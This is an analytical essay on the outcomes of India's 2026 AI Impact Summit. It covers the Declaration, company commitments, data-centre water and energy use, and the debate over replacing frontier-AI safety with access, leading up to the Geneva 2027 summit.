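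In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) compare the Declaration with agreements that governments intend to be binding. Recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, oblige the parties to change their laws so that data can flow freely and trade secrets get stricter protection, but they contain no real commitments on technology transfer. The comparison is fair because the same governments were willing to bind themselves on digital policy in trade agreements but not in the Declaration. India also sought hardware through a selective alliance. At the summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group formed to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals, which is open to chosen partners and not to the Global South at large.

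The Global AI Impact Commons, which opened with more than 80 accounts of AI projects, shares knowledge rather than computing power. One account covers Adalat AI, which Indian courtrooms use and African courts are now piloting. According to the entry, a shared common-law history and modest running costs make the system easy to copy, which is information a justice ministry could act on.

Singh and colleagues want the Commons to include failed deployments too. A minister who reads only about successful ones cannot tell whether a tool works in nine countries out of ten or in one. The Commons also needs permanent funding and staff to check what contributors submit. Chandrasekhar and Ávila argue that affected communities should have a say in running it.

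### The companies' commitments and delivery so far

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments contain two promises, one to publish usage data and one to improve testing across languages. Unusually for the summit's outputs, the first has a deadline. Kulkarni reports that the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, are to publish their statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. This requires little new work from some of them, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots. The promise on testing has no comparable measure, so a company could meet it with a single new benchmark.

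*Fortune* put the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". Neither is about safety in the sense used at Bletchley Park.

The early record of delivery consists mostly of launches. Two Indian officials reviewed the summit's outcomes in a government webcast five weeks later, and NeGD's account of the webcast lists what was launched, introduced or announced but gives no results. Computing power inside India is the area with firm numbers. Providing it applies the Progress sutra in its original sense, though at national scale. According to Kulkarni, the government had already provided more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and announced another 20,000. Singh and colleagues give a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The Press Information Bureau puts the subsidised price at under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the global rate.

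### Planet against Progress: the data centres

Two of the sutras conflict most plainly over India's data centres. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power. Nolan reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. If the two big pledges make up most of that sum, the timetables do not support his forecast, because even spending would bring only about $50 billion in two years. Some of the money was also not new. Google's $15 billion hub in Visakhapatnam often appears in lists of summit announcements, but it was already in the government's briefing of 8 February.

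Singh and colleagues give a sixfold increase in capacity, from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9, compared with the briefing's ninefold rise to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030. They start from a higher base than the briefing does. On their figures, data centres' share of India's electricity rises from under 1 percent to about 3 percent.

Their water estimates are harder to use. One of the essays gives 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt, which is inconsistent with its national totals of 150 billion litres in 2025 and 358 billion in 2030.

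| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.5 GW | 9 GW |
| Water use at 25.5 million litres per megawatt | 38 billion litres | 230 billion litres |
| National total in the essay | 150 billion litres | 358 billion litres |
| Litres per megawatt that the total implies | 100 million | 40 million |

The per-megawatt figure may cover only on-site cooling, while the totals may also include the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The essay does not define either. A difference in coverage would not fully reconcile them, because capacity grows sixfold in these figures and total water use only 2.4-fold. The estimates almost certainly come from separate models, so multiplying the per-megawatt figure by capacity is not a sound way to check the totals. Both estimates point to a large increase in water use.

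The problem is more local than national. India withdraws several hundred trillion litres of fresh water a year, so even 358 billion litres would be less than 0.1% of that. But most of the data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which Singh and colleagues call the most water-stressed cities in the country. A facility there that draws on groundwater or the municipal supply competes with households for water.

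Indian law backs Progress more strongly than Planet. The 2026–27 budget gave cloud providers that use Indian infrastructure a long tax holiday, and many states offer cheap land and electricity. There is a respectable case for building data centres, since India generates nearly a fifth of the world's data and has about 3 percent of the capacity to hold it. But a developer can build one without a full environmental impact assessment, because the 2006 rules do not explicitly cover such buildings, and MeitY's 2023 green guidelines carry no penalties. The government's Economic Survey warned in January that AI data centres could put "severe stress" on the grid and on groundwater.

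### Who ran the programme

Gupta, the lawyer who criticised the summit's Sanskrit names, analysed its 793 public events for a similar imbalance. He found that government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of the sessions and companies and industry associations another 35 percent, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. He also reported that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "accountability" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries.

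The shares of organisers are informative, although Gupta did not explain how he classified sessions with several hosts. The word count, which he called "rough", is weaker evidence. It counts one set of words across the whole agenda and the other in plenary titles, and a panel on farm credit may discuss caste without having the word in its title. Gupta published on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so his analysis describes the plan and not what speakers said. Its main finding still agrees with the Declaration, which has a section heading on growth but does not mention rights.

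### MANAV

By June 2026 Prime Minister Modi was using another formula, the "MANAV Vision". He told the G7 summit in Evian that it guided all of India's work on AI, according to Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026). *Manav* is Hindi for "human", and the letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive, and valid and legitimate.

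Most of the acronym's terms belong under People, and they bring back "inclusive" and "ethical", which are both missing from the Declaration. Sovereignty was in the Declaration but in none of the three sutras. None of the acronym's letters stands for the environment.

Modi also returned to safety, asking for AI that is "safe-by-design", with common standards and testing frameworks. He cited aviation and shipping as fields where global rules had worked. This went well beyond the Declaration. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said "We totally reject global governance of AI", and nothing in the Declaration conflicted with that position. The setting partly explains the difference, because the G7 session was about the "safe, rapid and efficient rollout" of AI and Modi did not need 90 governments to agree with him.

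In the Declaration, governments spoke of enabling "all countries" to develop and deploy AI. Modi's position on access in Evian was narrower. He still wanted AI's benefits to reach the whole Global South, but he asked for all democratic countries to have access to the frontier models needed to defend their networks.

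## The arguments for and against the change of focus

Some critics of the New Delhi summit thought it should have stayed focused on the dangers of the most capable AI models. Others liked the promise of wider access to AI but complained that India did not keep it. The summit's supporters often needed different arguments to answer each group.

### Losing the forum on severe risks

Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, which the AI news site published the week before the summit, makes the case for staying narrow. The reasoning has four steps:

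1. Only the United States and China can build frontier models, so an agreement on severe risks depends mostly on them and a handful of companies.
2. Governments with such models will discuss their dangers only in a small group.
3. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits were small enough, and they won concrete commitments.
4. Paris and New Delhi opened the series to nearly every AI topic, including many that the UN and others already covered.

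If all four hold, governments gave up the forum best suited to severe risks and got one more forum on development in return.

Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind it. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer he was "a bit worried" that seven chakras would dilute what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant would advise India to push one thing, or maybe two. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, after the summit, Anda Bologa reached a similar judgement, finding that the summit's playbooks and principles create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

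The third step is the weakest. China was not in the testing group at Bletchley and did not sign the Seoul Declaration, so the two countries that matter most in this argument never agreed on anything about testing with each other at a summit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, also doubts the value of the companies' promises, arguing that voluntary regimes can "create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. But the early summits did lead to government tests of models before release, and the New Delhi summit produced nothing comparable.

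Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, replied that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", and the summit kept a working group on safe and trusted AI. Transformer reported that the group planned a commons of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The commons exists, but the Declaration contains no such framework, and the American delegation rejected global governance outright.

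He also replied that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley because "the worst has not come true" in two years. That is poor evidence about models that did not exist two years earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest systems.

Supporters can also point to the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that began at Bletchley. Researchers presented it to governments around the time of the summit, so ministers continued to receive evidence on AI safety, although the report could not commit anyone to act on it.

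### Whether other bodies took up the work

A better defence of the New Delhi summit is that other bodies can deal with severe risks, and by the end of 2026 several had taken on that work.

Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A new UN scientific panel presented its first report there. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026), the report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI development and that the world does not share AI fairly. The panel thus raised both Bletchley's concern about safety and New Delhi's concern about fair distribution.

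Reich (2026) reported in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* that 22 heads of state and government pressed in September for tighter international oversight of the most capable systems. Their appeal was probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* attributes to Finland's president and Norway's prime minister.

France, which had dropped "safety" from the summit's name in 2024, issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. Its supporters committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

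Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that it was meant to close the gap between growing risks and many countries' capacity to handle them. Guterres then asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

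International discussion of AI safety continued after the summit series moved away from it. In February, Transformer complained that the series was copying the UN's work on development, and by November the UN was holding its own safety summit.

It is less clear that these bodies can do what the small summits did. A meeting of 170 countries has the problem Velasco described, since no government will discuss the worrying behaviour of an unreleased model in front of all the others. The Paris Call comes closest to the Seoul commitments because the companies signed it, but like them it is voluntary, and company signatures cannot replace talks between the American and Chinese governments.

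The Paris Call also lists the efforts that laid its groundwork. The list includes the Seoul commitments but not the New Delhi summit, although the French also left out Bletchley and their own 2025 summit.

### Access as a condition of legitimacy

Nidhi Singh and her colleagues defend the change of focus. They argue that most countries will use AI that others build. Whether these countries benefit depends on their access to computing power, data and working applications, and rules written without them could lock in the lead of those who already have such access. They conclude that governments should treat access as an organising principle of AI cooperation rather than a secondary matter to take up after safety.

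IndiaAI's officials made the same case. But when Abhishek Singh listed the summit's goals for Transformer, he put "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" second and wider access to computing, datasets and algorithms third. Carnegie India was a knowledge partner to one of the working groups and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons, so it is not a detached observer either.

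The argument is a good one for putting access on the agenda, but it doesn't show that safety had to get less attention. A country that cannot test models itself has more reason than most to care whether others test them. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a governance non-profit, called the safety field's neglect of the Global South "a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety at the summit.

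Critics also doubt that India delivered the legitimacy it promised. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that about 600,000 people attended, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The comparison overstates New Delhi's advantage, because its summit was open to the public and included a huge exhibition.

Alanoca and Okolo argue that the crowd had little influence. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who said that the main discussions excluded civil society groups on the day the technology chief executives attended. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson raised these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. She did welcome that, for the first time, people could come without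 an invitation.

Nidhi Singh writes about states, while Alanoca and Okolo write about people outside government, so both arguments can be right. A summit can make Rwanda's government co-chair of a working group without giving a Rwandan trade union any say.

In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026), Amber Sinha, who runs the digital-rights network EDRi, attacks the idea of access itself. Sinha argues that "democratisation" came to mean more data and infrastructure for domestic companies, combined with American-style deregulation. In Sinha's view, this benefits a few large technology firms, foreign and Indian, and a small part of local industry.

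Sinha published this during the summit, before the Declaration came out. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is broader than that description, but it is voluntary, and the computing power India has delivered is for users in India. Judged by results, Sinha's argument is the stronger one so far.

A month earlier, the AI Now Institute had raised a related worry that wider access can leave ownership unchanged. It asked whether India's start-ups would be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies".

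### Principles that rule nothing out

A guiding principle should help people choose, so it has to rule something out, and the sutras rule out almost nothing. The AI Now Institute wrote that the summit's themes "may be intentionally broad but can appear unfocused". It also misnamed one of the sutras, listing "People, Power, and Planet" with "Power" in place of "Progress". A single mistake is weak evidence, but it suggests that the names are only loosely tied to any content.

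Abhishek Singh bristled when Transformer asked him about the summit's lack of focus. "The agenda is quite wide and comprehensive," he said, but the complaint was that it was too wide.

A more serious reply comes from Tejas Bharadwaj, one of Singh's co-authors, who notes that every G7 country endorsed the Declaration, as did China and Russia. He takes this as a sign that India balanced very different approaches to AI. On this view, the principles had to be vague for everyone to agree.

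The sutras probably do not deserve the credit. The Declaration barely mentions them, and if its wording persuaded the United States to sign, it was probably because the drafters cut words such as "inclusive". Rivals can also agree on a more specific text. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which named catastrophic harm as a possibility. India may not have been able to repeat that in 2026, because the United States had a different government by then, but the example weakens the claim that a broad text was necessary.

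CEPA thinks a signature on such a text isn't worth much, because "the bar is low". The text contains no duties, so endorsing it reveals very little about what a government will do.

The signatures still have some value. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it was also non-binding. They evidently thought that signing would have drawbacks, perhaps because other governments could quote the statement later. By the same reasoning, their signatures in New Delhi show that they did not mind being quoted on anything in that text. This is a modest gain for a poorer country that wants to cite the passage on affordable access. The separate endorsements of the summit's individual outputs, which far fewer governments gave, are a better guide to intentions.

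Breadth may also keep the summit series going. One governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing about the New Delhi summit was that it happened, since governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong by 2029. Transformer called gratitude for a forum's existence "a depressingly low bar", and it is, but building a new forum during a crisis would be harder. Swiss officials expect political summits on AI to become more important as disputes such as the one over American chip exports deepen, according to papers from the communications office, BAKOM (2026).

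### The summit as a trade fair

Sinha argues that France and India both ran their summits as trade events, with private investment in domestic AI as the overriding aim. This is risky because a government seeking a company's investment is badly placed to make demands of it. Abhishek Singh's wish to present India as the world's AI provider and the investment pledges of more than $200 billion both fit this account.

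There is no direct evidence that any investor's pledge changed the wording of the Declaration. The reported American objections better explain its omissions. Commercial influence is easier to see in the summit programme, because companies and industry bodies helped organise many of the sessions.

The obvious defence is that developing countries need AI investment and adoption. Even Transformer accepts that most of them are "understandably more worried about access" than about catastrophe. Singh and colleagues add that many promising AI tools never get beyond a pilot, so a health ministry may gain more from learning how another country paid for and ran such a tool than from another debate about frontier models.

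This argument is stronger for India than for the rest of the Global South. Money that an Indian conglomerate spends on Indian data centres does nothing for Kenya. The AI Now Institute points out that developing countries also compete for the same investors, with Rwanda and Nigeria offering themselves as places to scale up AI products. India also sells software platforms to other countries in the Global South. The Impact Commons and the testing tools are more useful to those countries than the total investment.

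Sinha would have preferred India to organise the middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry like America's or China's. They could pool resources and use their combined markets to bargain with AI suppliers. That would also have been a trade strategy, but it would have benefited other countries as well as India.

### Proposals for reforming the series

Velasco and her co-authors proposed splitting the series into two tracks. A core group of leading countries and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI, and a wider group would work on AI in the public interest. This would partly address the complaints about access and lost focus. However, countries outside the core would have no say over risks they share, which is the exclusion Adams and others object to. The core group could reduce this problem by reporting to the wider one.

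Other proposals concern follow-up. In *Building Momentum*, Partnership on AI promises to track whether governments and companies have kept their commitments from all four summits, a step the French programme left out in 2025. This tracking is probably the easiest useful reform proposed, though someone else should check the findings because large AI companies helped found Partnership on AI. Sinha recalls early hopes that the summits would become like the UN climate conferences, where each meeting builds on the promises of the last.

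Bharadwaj suggests discussing an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models independently. Mostly companies and a few state institutes can afford good testing. A shared body would give poorer countries evidence for claims they now have to take on trust, though companies would first have to let it examine their models.

Alanoca and Okolo ask for civil society groups to help design the agenda, for dates that suit people from different regions, and for financial support. The financial support matters because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities.

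Swiss participants in a consultation in spring 2026 mostly wanted practical tools. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, and reports clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Contributors asked for audit templates, pilot projects and "proof of implementation". They also wanted Switzerland's summit to address military AI and humanitarian law, which had been marginal in New Delhi. Some at the roundtable wanted less "risk rhetoric". The organisers do not present the consultation as a representative survey, but it suggests the Swiss AI community was closer to New Delhi's outlook than to Bletchley's.

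### Geneva 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. The Geneva theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

The word "safe" is back after it was missing from the previous summit's Declaration. It now describes how AI is used, whereas at Bletchley governments worried about how companies develop the models. A hospital can use a model carefully without knowing whether its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities.

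Of the three sutras, the Swiss priorities most clearly retain Progress, almost by name. They omit the environment and human rights, although Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (November 2025) had named human rights as one focus. In July the Swiss minister in charge, Albert Rösti, called for AI "firmly anchored" in human rights, but he was speaking for a coalition of about forty countries.

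Preparations for the next summit continue to cover subjects India emphasised. La Télé reports that Switzerland wants to stress participation by developing countries. Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) reports that Indian and Swiss officials discussed access to computing, data sharing and the energy use of data centres at an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru.

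The Swiss government has also addressed the trade-fair problem. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, which is little enough for a government to keep that promise. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to lead the preparations, but this does not mean that Switzerland has adopted the idea of a CERN for auditing AI.

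In the autumn, members of the Swiss parliament's lower house from every parliamentary group pushed to go further, demanding that global AI risks be at the centre of the summit, as Schurter (2026) reported in October in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. In mid-November the government rejected a first motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

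Twelve days later Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician and one of the members behind the cross-party demand, wrote that the government now supported their motion after some hesitation. The two reports probably concern different motions. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, wants Geneva to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and independent capacity to test models that their makers now mostly test themselves. He is an advocate describing his own success, so he may overstate the government's enthusiasm.

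It is harder to establish whether the AI incidents of 2026 caused any of this. The government chose its priorities in August, before the September call by 22 leaders, the new Paris Call and the Barbados summit, and it has not cited any incident as a reason in its announcements. BAKOM does say the framework is meant to stay open to new developments. Safety is again one of the summit's stated aims and a political issue in the host country, but no government has yet committed to negotiate on severe risks in Geneva.
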